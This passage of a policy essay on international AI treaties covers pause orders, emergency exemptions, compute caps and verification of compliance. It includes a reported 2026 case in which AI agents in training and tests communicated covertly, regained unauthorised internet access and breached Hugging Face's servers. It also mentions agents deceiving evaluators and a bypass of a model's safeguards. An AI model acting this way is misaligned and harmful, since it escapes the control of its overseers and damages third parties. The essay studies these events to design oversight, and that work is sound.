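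Additive rules work best with several institutions. If one collects incident reports from Asia and another from Europe, the two can share their reports, and the worst likely result is duplicated effort. Reciprocal rules can also start in small groups, provided the groups use compatible tests so that they can merge later. A training cap can't be divided in this way, because a second organisation with a higher limit would let any developer that could move to its jurisdiction lawfully avoid the lower one.

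## Emergency powers to halt training, and exemptions for states in an emergency

A cap on training would fail if a state could accept it and then exempt itself by declaring an emergency. But the body supervising the cap would need its own emergency powers, because a dangerous run could finish before the members called a vote. People use the term "emergency power" for both a state's exemption from the cap and the body's power to halt a run, although the two have opposite effects on states.

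An emergency order is a temporary instruction, such as an order to halt a training run, that a body issues through a faster procedure than usual. An exemption frees a state from an obligation in stated circumstances, such as war. To define either, a treaty must specify what triggers it, who declares it, what it permits, how long it lasts and who reviews it. Drafters usually cover the first three but often neglect the time limit and the reviewer, which do the most to prevent abuse.

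### Pause orders in the AI drafts

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, and they or other public bodies would test each model above it during development, with access to the model's internal workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk of misuse or malfunction, including loss of human control, the member states would have to make sure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory. The paper argues that the treaty needs both the United States and China.

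The proposal is inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof. In one sentence, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so the developer has to convince them. In the next, development pauses if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. When the tests are inconclusive, as they often will be, the first rule would stop development and the second would let it continue.

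Researchers disagree about who should bear this burden of proof. Luca Righetti, whose argument the proposal summarises, assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. He recommends tests clear enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead want developers to provide evidence that a model is safe, though they concede that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. A randomised trial could easily take longer than the training run, so it would make sense to let reasonable doubt justify a short pause and to require stronger evidence for a long one.

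The proposal also leaves open how long a pause lasts, and what happens if the American and Chinese institutes disagree about a model.

*Article IV* of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids such disagreements by giving the decision to a single agency, the ISIA. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can pause the run, or a class of runs, until it considers them safe. For example, if one company's training method taught a model to deceive its testers, the agency could stop every monitored run that used the same method.

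The article does not define "worrisome", set a time limit for a pause, or provide for an appeal against one. It does let states appeal against delays in approval, so a company waiting to start a run would have a remedy, while a company paused nine tenths of the way through a run would not.

### Health emergencies and the Security Council

The WHO's emergency procedure is much more complete. The director-general can declare an emergency when an extraordinary event threatens other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. He does so after hearing a committee of experts, but does not have to follow its advice. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the fifteen committee members were against it. Once he has declared an emergency, he can issue recommendations, which expire after three months unless he renews them.

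States may ignore the WHO's emergency recommendations. Its director-general declared Covid-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, a month after the WHO learned of the first cases, and advised against travel restrictions. Dozens of governments imposed them anyway. The WHO can still use a declaration to warn every health ministry at once of a serious danger, and a similar declaration about AI could give a cautious government grounds to use powers it already had under national law.

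The Security Council, whose decisions are binding, can act quickly when its permanent members agree. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, it demanded that Iraq withdraw, and it imposed sanctions four days later. Under Article 40 of the UN Charter, it can call for provisional measures, which are meant to stop a situation from getting worse and do not prejudge anyone's legal claims. Such measures would suit a pause in training, because the council could stop a run without first finding that the developer had done anything wrong.

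The veto makes such an order against an American or Chinese developer very unlikely. The charter also sets no expiry date for the council's measures, so unless the resolution includes one, they continue until the council votes to end them. An AI body could improve on both arrangements by issuing orders that are binding, like the Security Council's, but expire automatically, like the WHO's recommendations.

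### Warning signs agreed in advance

Governments could reduce arguments during a crisis by agreeing beforehand on what would trigger a pause. Wagman proposes this for the United States and China. Her warning signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities. She also lists development practices that make it harder for humans to see what the systems are doing, and unusual increases in computing power. If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps in development would slow or stop.

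She argues that the two governments disagree about surveillance, censorship and military use but share an interest in keeping control of AI. They also don't need to agree on a permanent speed limit. Waiting until a model can already evade control would be too late, so they would have to act on signs that appear earlier.

Each sign would need a numerical threshold to be usable. For example, developers might have to suspend cyber evaluations within a day if agents tried to deceive the testers in more than one run in a thousand. A fixed threshold makes it harder for a government to argue that its own company is a special case. But it also gives companies an incentive to monitor less carefully, since a poor monitor will record fewer attempts. The agreement would therefore have to specify the monitor as well as the threshold.

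### War, trade and a pesticide

Exemptions in existing treaties range from almost unlimited to very narrow. Article 89 of the Chicago Convention preserves freedom of action for states in war, whether fighting or neutral, and for any state that declares a national emergency and notifies ICAO's council. The article doesn't define an emergency, limit its length or provide for review. Declaring one can be easy. The United States had more than 40 in force in 2025, the oldest dating from 1979.

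Article 9 of the convention is a narrower alternative, which lets a state close its airspace temporarily in exceptional circumstances if it treats the aircraft of all other states alike. The United States closed its airspace to nearly all civil flights after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and began to reopen it two days later.

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must be taken during a war or other emergency in international relations, or relate to nuclear materials, trade in arms, or trade in goods that supply a military establishment. A state may also withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests.

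Governments long disagreed about whether anyone could review such a claim. In 2016 Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia. Russia invoked Article XXI, and the United States supported its view that a panel could not review that claim. The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* ruled in April 2019 that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify. A state may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must have a plausible connection to those interests.

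Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 met the test. In December 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium fell under the exception. The United States refused to accept the rulings and appealed to a body that no longer had any judges. A workable legal test can therefore still fail to restrain a powerful state.

The narrowest exemption is for methyl bromide, a pesticide restricted under the Montreal Protocol. Under a 1997 decision, a state that notifies the secretariat may use up to 20 tonnes in an emergency. Experts then assess whether the use met the criteria for critical uses and report to the next meeting of the parties, which can give guidance for future emergencies. This exemption is separate from the larger critical-use exemptions that led to *NRDC v. EPA*. Twenty tonnes is about 0.2% of what the parties allowed the United States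 for critical uses in 2005.

### A training run declared a matter of national security

Suppose an AI treaty bans runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a member wants to train a model for its armed forces with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It says that national security requires the run. How much that claim achieves depends on which of these clauses the drafters copied:

| Clause copied | What the government must do | What it may train | Time limit | Review |
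|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, Article 89 | Declare a national emergency and notify the body | Anything | None | None |
| Trade, Article XXI | Claim a military purpose or an international emergency | Anything plausibly connected to the claim | None for military supply; otherwise while the emergency lasts | A panel, if another state complains |
| Methyl bromide | Notify the body of a specific emergency | Runs up to a fixed size | None, but the size limit applies | Experts and the next meeting of members, afterwards |

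The aviation clause would free the government from the cap. The trade clause looks stricter, but a model for the armed forces might qualify as military supply even without an emergency. The government could also refuse to disclose details of the run. If another member complained, a panel as slow as the one in the Russian case would rule more than two and a half years later, long after the run had finished.

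With a clause like the one for methyl bromide, the treaty might allow up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in an emergency, for example to retrain a model that defends hospitals during a cyberattack. The military run would be 25 times that limit. Only this clause, of the three, would preserve the cap.

But the comparison with a pesticide is imperfect, because twenty more tonnes do a little more damage to the ozone layer, whereas a little more computation might be enough for a developer to reach the ability that the cap was meant to prevent. The emergency allowance would therefore have to stay below the level the drafters considered dangerous, and the ordinary threshold would have to be lower still. Governments that wanted military AI would resist this, and might demand that the treaty exclude military runs from the start. If the exclusion were explicit, the other members would at least know how little the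 cap covered.

### The Hugging Face attack, day by day

The attack of July 2026 is a useful test of emergency procedures because its timeline is unusually well documented. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The right-hand column assumes that each procedure was in force and that the United States did not obstruct it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What could have acted |
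|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in an OpenAI training run leaves a message for other agents | An agency monitoring the run, if it noticed |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees such messages and unauthorised internet access | A pause order or an agreed warning sign, if the team had to report it |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | An institute with power to keep tests from restarting |
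| 8 July | Agents have regained internet access during resumed tests | The same institute |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | Only an automatic stop |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | A general declaration addressed to all developers |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests | OpenAI itself |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | A binding order to OpenAI, if it told the body |
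| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | Any public procedure, including the Security Council |
| 7 August | OpenAI finds that another model, Astra, may have critical cyber abilities | A pause under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | A body that decides when training resumes |

The agents attacked Hugging Face during security tests, and Article IV allows the agency to pause only training runs. Read literally, it could not have stopped those tests. But the early signs appeared during training, 60 days before the break-in, and an agency monitoring the run would have had a chance to act on them. (The draft would have banned a run of that size anyway, so the comparison supposes a treaty with the same powers and higher limits.)

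The largest missed opportunity was in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders who responded to the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or what the communication meant. A duty to tell an outside body about unauthorised internet access within, say, three days would have given that body about six weeks to respond.

Wagman's warning signs might have helped too, but the case also illustrates the measurement problem. Using monitors improved with lessons from the attack, OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased during training. The monitors it had in May and June might therefore have given a reassuringly low figure.

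By 16 July the public knew about the intrusion but not its source. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents, and eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that Hugging Face had not determined which model was responsible. A body with power to issue binding orders would not have known which developer to send one to. A body able to make a WHO-style declaration could have advised every developer to suspend cyber tests and check their isolation. That would have been useful, because OpenAI's agents were still active inside OpenAI's own network and OpenAI did not notice for another three days.

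Once OpenAI had identified its agents, an order to stop the tests would have added little because the company was already stopping them. Outside control over when to resume would have mattered more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release, but gives no start date. The largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI alone decided what to pause and what evidence would justify restarting.

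Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate such pacing. The company said the new safeguards were not a direct response to the attack, so it would be wrong to treat the whole pause as an emergency measure against one incident.

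OpenAI's new internal procedure is far faster than anything a council could manage. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the run or test. An international body could require every frontier developer to adopt such a rule, and itself decide whether they may resume after a serious alert.

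The cost of false alarms would be tolerable if the stops were short. At the $2 an hour per chip assumed earlier, a run on 100,000 chips costs $200,000 an hour. Ten mistaken one-hour stops a month would cost $2 million, or about 1.4% of the month's computing bill. A longer pause makes a mistake more expensive and strengthens the case for outside review.

### The American order of June 2026

A government with legal power over a company can act within hours. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter that led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence to export or transfer the models, including to its own foreign employees. The law firm calls using export controls on AI models unprecedented.

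The order worked as a national emergency measure, although its legal basis was ordinary export-control law. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department cited, among other provisions, a power to impose "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. The department can also privately tell a company that it needs a licence, and had often done so for semiconductor exports to China, according to an article in Just Security. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

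The government did not publish its reasons for the directive, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and without the government's reasons, outsiders could not tell whether it was right.

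The order also received little review. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Late in June the government allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively, as DW reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Other developers would find it hard to prepare for that standard.

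*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that informal negotiation ended the restrictions. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such regulation by the president less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

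The episode suggests that an emergency order can take effect quickly, but in most other respects it is a poor model for an international body. The order cut off customers around the world without giving their governments a say, and it stopped only the use of finished models, not training. A treaty could require each government to have a similar power over training and to send the body written reasons within a few days of using it.

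### Powers that outlast the emergency

The main objection to emergency powers is that they tend to become permanent. *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) examines this through cases from the Security Council, the WHO and the European Union. In 2003, during the SARS epidemic, the WHO warned travellers away from affected cities without clear legal authority to do so. Two years later its members wrote emergency powers into the International Health Regulations. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that organisations don't always keep the powers they assume in a crisis, and that the outcome depends largely on whether critics can persuade others that the powers are disproportionate.

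J. Benton Heath argues in *The New National Security Challenge to the Economic Order* (2020) that exemptions for states written for temporary crises can become permanent policy. Governments increasingly treat cyberattacks, disease and climate change as security threats, and unlike most wars, these have no clear end. AI would closely fit this pattern, because the knowledge of how to build a dangerous model remains once developers have it, and a government could keep saying that the emergency continued.

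The statute governing American export controls, for example, lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year until Congress passed a new statute in 2018. They relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Tech Policy Press mentions as another law that may be relevant to controls on AI.

Expiry dates are the usual safeguard, but they work only if renewal is difficult. The International Health Regulations say that temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after an emergency is declared. The WHO director-general was still issuing them for Covid-19 in January 2023, after three assemblies had met. South Africa's constitution makes each stage of renewal harder. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless a majority of the National Assembly extends it, for up to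 three months, and any later extension needs 60% of the members. An AI body could let its staff order a seven-day pause, but require a majority of the council to extend it to 30 days and two thirds for any further extension.

But a strict expiry rule can be dangerous if the model is dangerous, because a government that wanted its company to continue could withhold its vote and wait for the deadline. To prevent this, the treaty could send the run back to the ordinary approval procedure when the order expires. The staff's emergency power would still end on the set date, but the developer would need permission to resume training.

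An order that is permanent by default can be hard to end. The Security Council's 1990 sanctions on Iraq could be lifted only by a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Most lasted until May 2003, after the American-led invasion had removed the government they targeted.

In October 2001 the Security Council put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, which froze his assets without a hearing. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2008 that the EU had violated his rights by enforcing the listing without giving him the evidence against him. The Security Council created an independent ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal, and Kadi came off the list in 2012. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removing someone, the removal takes effect after 60 days unless the responsible committee unanimously decides otherwise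 or a member refers the case to the full council.

An appeal panel for AI could use the same default on a shorter timescale. If the panel found the staff's grounds for a pause inadequate, the pause would end after five days unless the council voted by a large majority to keep it. That would give the council time to correct a dangerous mistake by the panel, while preventing one hostile government from keeping a rival's run on hold. The panel would need access to the staff's evidence, including confidential test results, to check their claims of danger.

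Compensation would discourage careless orders. There is a precedent in Article 110 of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which entitles a vessel to compensation if a foreign warship boards it on an unfounded suspicion of piracy and it did nothing to justify the boarding. For AI, the sums could be large enough to deter the body from acting at all. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost $67 million, not far below the chemical weapons organisation's annual budget of about €80 million. A fund paid for by developers could cover idle chips but not lost profits, and pay only when the staff had acted without reasonable grounds.

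States that claim an exemption could also have to compensate the other members. In trade law, a government that restricts a sudden surge of imports to protect an industry must try to agree compensation with the exporting countries. Under a training cap, the exempted state could lose access to the members' shared computing power and confidential test results for as long as the exemption lasted. This would be safer than letting other countries exceed the cap too, which should not be allowed because it would multiply the risk.

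## How compliance would be checked and enforced

An order to pause a training run achieves nothing if the developer can ignore it unnoticed. To enforce its rules, an AI body would have to find out what developers are doing, decide whether they have broken a rule, and give other states a way to respond. It would also have to check whether the rules had any effect, because governments can comply with an agreement that changes nothing.

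### Keeping a rule and changing behaviour

A state complies with a rule when its conduct matches what the rule requires. The rule is effective when it makes states or developers act differently than they would have without it. A country with no frontier developers complies with a training cap without doing anything. But a developer that cuts a planned run from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁵ is still in breach, even though the cap has reduced the run's computation by 98%.

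Formal compliance, meaning the right laws and complete reports, is even weaker evidence. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries reported that production of CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, had fallen to almost zero. In 2018 scientists who measure the gas in the air announced that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Another team traced between 40% and 60% of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. The parties learned that the official figures had been wrong for years only because anyone can sample the atmosphere. A training run leaves no such trace, so inspectors need access to chips, buildings or people.

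Even if developers change their behaviour, that may not make anyone safer. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that inspectors might prove that a developer stayed under a limit on computing operations, but someone would still have to show that the limit addresses the danger. Their RAND working paper, based on published research and 18 expert interviews, covers only how to verify compliance.

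### Declarations, cloud records and chip registers

Checking normally starts with a declaration, in which a developer or its government reports a planned run, its size and where it will take place. A declaration is only a claim, but it gives inspectors something to compare with other evidence. Suppose a company declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips, which takes about 29 days if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Its data centre holds 50,000 chips. In the framework by Baker and colleagues, inspectors would have to establish four things:

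1. The declared computation really produced the model the company shows them.
2. The model has the properties the rules require, such as acceptable test results.
3. The other 40,000 chips were doing something permitted.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could carry out a forbidden run.

Cloud providers can help with the third. Their records show who rented how many chips and for how long, which is enough to identify customers who could be training a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a further check, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run. If a secret run occupied 5% of a data centre's chips, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1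 − 0.95⁶⁰). But the auditor learns only that the chip is busy, and it might be answering customers' questions.

Chip tracking is relevant to the fourth. Belfield would start by giving every advanced chip a unique identity number and listing it in a register, then add records of each sale and random audits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks for checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. The three types test whether a chip is still where the exporter said it would be, whether the buyer is genuine, and whether anyone is using the chip for a prohibited purpose. The US Commerce Department, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. The checks are meant for export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think they could also help to monitor an international agreement.

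A lower limit on training compute requires a more complete register of chips. Suppose a country has two million AI chips and inspectors account for 99% of them. The missing 20,000 would take almost four years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 145 days for 10²⁶, and only 35 hours for 10²⁴. The same register would therefore help a lot in enforcing a cap at 10²⁷ FLOP but very little in enforcing the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, unless inspectors had other ways of finding the missing chips.

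AI Frontiers suggests a way to find undeclared chips. Because few companies make the chips, governments could obtain complete production and sales records from them, subtract the chips in declared data centres, and look for the rest in satellite images and electricity use. With cooling, 20,000 chips draw about 30 megawatts, which is hard to hide in one place. Spread over forty sites, they would be much less conspicuous, but also harder to use for a single run.

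### Inspectors and whistleblowers

The AI Frontiers article also proposes whole-lab inspection, under which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies. They would read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, most of which the companies already collect for their own purposes. They could use AI agents to search this material for signs of a violation, and could also question staff and examine the hardware. This access would let inspectors enforce rules that a chip register could not support, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without supervision, or a ban on further training that makes a model much more capable.

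Mutual inspection would let each country's inspectors learn the other's trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that those secrets leak anyway, through departing employees, published research and espionage. This is probably true of many methods, but a company that loses some secrets to spies still has reason not to hand over the rest, especially to inspectors sent by the government it would most suspect of the spying. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a general problem, in which measures that give the other side more assurance may also expose something valuable, and limiting that exposure leaves more doubt. Better AI tools for analysing the evidence make it easier both to detect violations and to spy.

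In September, Anthropic committed to a milder form of inside access. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, outside evaluators would get offices, badges, company laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI promised to follow. Because the companies would invite the evaluators, this can't replace a right of entry. It would show how much resident outsiders can find out, though nobody has yet tried such an arrangement between rival states.

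Employees may know about a violation that inspectors have missed. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among the methods that need little preparation. If 200 people knew about a secret run, and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. This calculation is unreliable in a police state, where employees do not decide independently and most may keep quiet. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but outsiders learned its true extent only after a scientist defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons took effect.

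### Machines that check without revealing secrets

Engineers hope to avoid some of this conflict by using machines to examine the evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme in which special-purpose hardware in each country's data centres would record what the chips do. A separate data centre, verified by both countries, would analyse the records with privacy-preserving computations, so that each government would learn whether the other had kept to the rules without seeing its code or data. The scheme is for data centres. Detailed checks on AI in mobile devices, and especially in weapons, are likely to face severe political obstacles, according to the report.

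Baker and colleagues describe the hardware in more detail. One option is for security features in the chips to keep a reliable log of what each chip had run. Another is a network tap, a device on the cables between chips that copies the data passing through them for confidential comparison with the declared work. A third uses power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computation took place. The developer would save intermediate copies of its model, and a trusted cluster would repeat short stretches of the training to check whether it got the same result. If the confirmed work accounted for all the computation estimated from the power readings, the chips would have had no capacity left for an undeclared run.

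Each kind of evidence still has a gap:

| Evidence | What it can show | What is missing or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What the developer claims to have done | Any proof of the claim |
| Cloud records | Large customers and how long they used the chips | The purpose of the work, and chips that developers own themselves |
| Chip register | How many chips exist and where they should be | Smuggled and unregistered chips, and what any chip is doing |
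| Resident inspectors | Code, messages and working practices in declared places | Undeclared places, and whether rival powers would admit them |
| Features in chips | What each chip has run | Protection against a state that tampers with the chips or their design |
| Network taps | Whether the traffic between chips matches the declared work | A reliable method of analysing the traffic |
| Power readings and repeated training | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computation | Tests that detect code and data designed to fool the check |
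| Whistleblowers and interviews | Intentions, deception and hidden sites | How many people will speak, and whether they tell the truth |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification. But they expect that determined states could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Most of these devices do not yet exist in the form required, and nobody has tested a complete system against a government trying to defeat it.

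This is a reason to start the engineering before a treaty exists. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical skills together. The research would cost very little compared with a frontier training run, and it could begin before either government accepts a limit.

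### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed building the limit into the hardware. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in an interview with Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training. These chips could also block any model that had not passed safety tests. The researchers have in mind a pause of about ten years, which both the United States and China would have to want.

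Inspectors' work would be hardest at the start, because existing chips can be used for training. Governments would have to find and register the great majority of these chips and check that their owners used them only for inference until they wore out or became obsolete. Fithian argues that this is manageable because a violation would be so large. He estimates that OpenAI trained its model Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and a violator would have to hide a similar operation while pretending that the chips were serving paying customers. He admits that the verification tools will take time to become reliable.

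In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian and Holliday, with the economist Barry Eichengreen, emphasise how few suppliers governments would have to control. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and each machine travels in 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. The column also describes chips with an approved model built into the circuits. These already exist, but they would make more commercial sense during a pause than they do now, when a new model replaces the old one every few months.

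Refusing unapproved models is important because inference-only chips could otherwise help train new ones. Part of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, in which the model generates attempts at a task. Inference-only chips that accepted any model could do this part, leaving only the learning to a smaller number of old chips. Chips that ran only approved models would prevent this, because every update creates a new, unapproved model. Under the plan, people could still get more out of an approved model with better tools and prompts.

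### Who decides, and how fast

Evidence of cheating is rarely conclusive, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. War on the Rocks describes the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgments about how much of that uncertainty to tolerate. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

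A treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so that inspectors don't have to prove that a locked building contains a forbidden cluster. Baker and colleagues note that this is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation. The rule would also help against governments that block access for their own reasons, as the US government did with Britain's AI Security Institute until October 2026. Without a treaty, the institute had no right of access, even though Britain is a close ally and wanted to test the models for safety, not copy them. Testing the models after release would have been a poor substitute, because early access is meant to find dangers before the public can use a model.

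The American order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models had the opposite fault, because the consequence came before any tested finding. Rasser recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, and the order followed within a day. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the claim. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would examine such evidence by a standard procedure and have proportionate emergency powers. Allied countries would eventually recognise each other's reviews. An international body would also need to separate the company that reports a danger from the people who confirm it, especially when that company competes with the model's developer.

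Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) agrees that mutual restraint benefits both, but adds that the agreement holds only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance by the other.

The paper applies this test to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Suppose one side starts a secret run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, which would take about 145 days. If a discrepancy appears after 60 days, an inspection takes 30 more, and the members need another 30 to agree on a finding, they have about 25 days to act before the run ends.

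That margin shrinks if training becomes more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume in the MIRI draft, a year later the same cluster could reach the same ability in 48 days, before the discrepancy appeared. After five years, about 400 chips could do in 145 days what now takes 100,000 chips the same time. A long pause therefore needs either limits on research into algorithms, which are much harder to check than data centres, or inspectors who get steadily better at finding small clusters.

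### Markets, chips and force

Most of the proposed consequences would cut a state off from trade. Under the 2023 plan by Trager and colleagues to certify states, members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. A developer in an uncertified state would lose foreign customers, and so might a carmaker there that used its model. The ban could be expensive for a country that depends on exports. It would also be difficult to administer, because customs officers can't tell which model helped design an imported gearbox.

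The parties to the Montreal Protocol ran into the same difficulty. From 1990 they banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they banned exports to them. They later restricted products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, but concluded in 1993 that it was not feasible to ban products made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. Similarly, members of an AI treaty could probably ban an uncertified country's models, but not everything its companies had made with them. Another useful rule in the protocol lets a country outside the treaty trade as if it were a member once the parties have determined that it meets the limits.

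Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national regulators and a Secure Chips Agreement under which only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips, which are relatively easy to trace. Together they would resemble the IAEA and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The "Chips for Peace" plan published by Lawfare is similar. The United States and its allies would regulate their own developers, use their lead in the supply chain to set the rules, and share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out.

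Denying a country new chips would make it fall behind, but slowly. If the world's computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as in Stanford's estimate, a country with 10% of it and no new chips would have 3% after one year and less than 1% after two. Its existing chips would still work, and it could finish a run already under way. The threat is therefore most useful before a state decides to cheat. It would have little force against the United States, which designs most of the chips, and it might encourage China to build its own complete supply chain.

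The MIRI draft allows the strongest enforcement. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, members may take "protective actions" against it, whether or not it has joined the treaty. These include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. Members should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, keep civilian harm to a minimum, and stop once the threat is over. They may not use the danger as a pretext to take territory or change a government.

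| Measure | What the target loses | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import ban on AI from uncertified states | Foreign customers | Exporting countries with small home markets | AI used in making other products is hard to trace |
| Chips only for certified states | New computing power | Countries that import all their chips | It does not affect chips already installed |
| Montreal's limits on trade with non-members | Trade in the restricted goods in both directions | Countries that have not joined | It does not in itself punish members that cheat |
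| Protective actions | The project or the data centre | A run that nothing else can stop in time | It could start a war |

Only the last would reliably act within the 25 days in the example. It is also the least credible against nuclear powers, which are the states most able to carry out a secret frontier run. A treaty can't simply legalise it, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties and prohibits the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. Members might argue that they had consented in advance to strikes on their own territory, but that argument would not cover a country that never joined. A better way to stop a run quickly would be to equip declared data centres with a shutdown mechanism that both the host government and the body could trigger. Baker and colleagues advise that several parties should have to approve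 any such use of verification equipment, so that no government can switch off a rival's computers on its own.

### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization have promised, with exceptions, not to ban imports or exports and not to treat one member's goods worse than another's. An import ban on AI from uncertified states would break both promises unless an exception applied.

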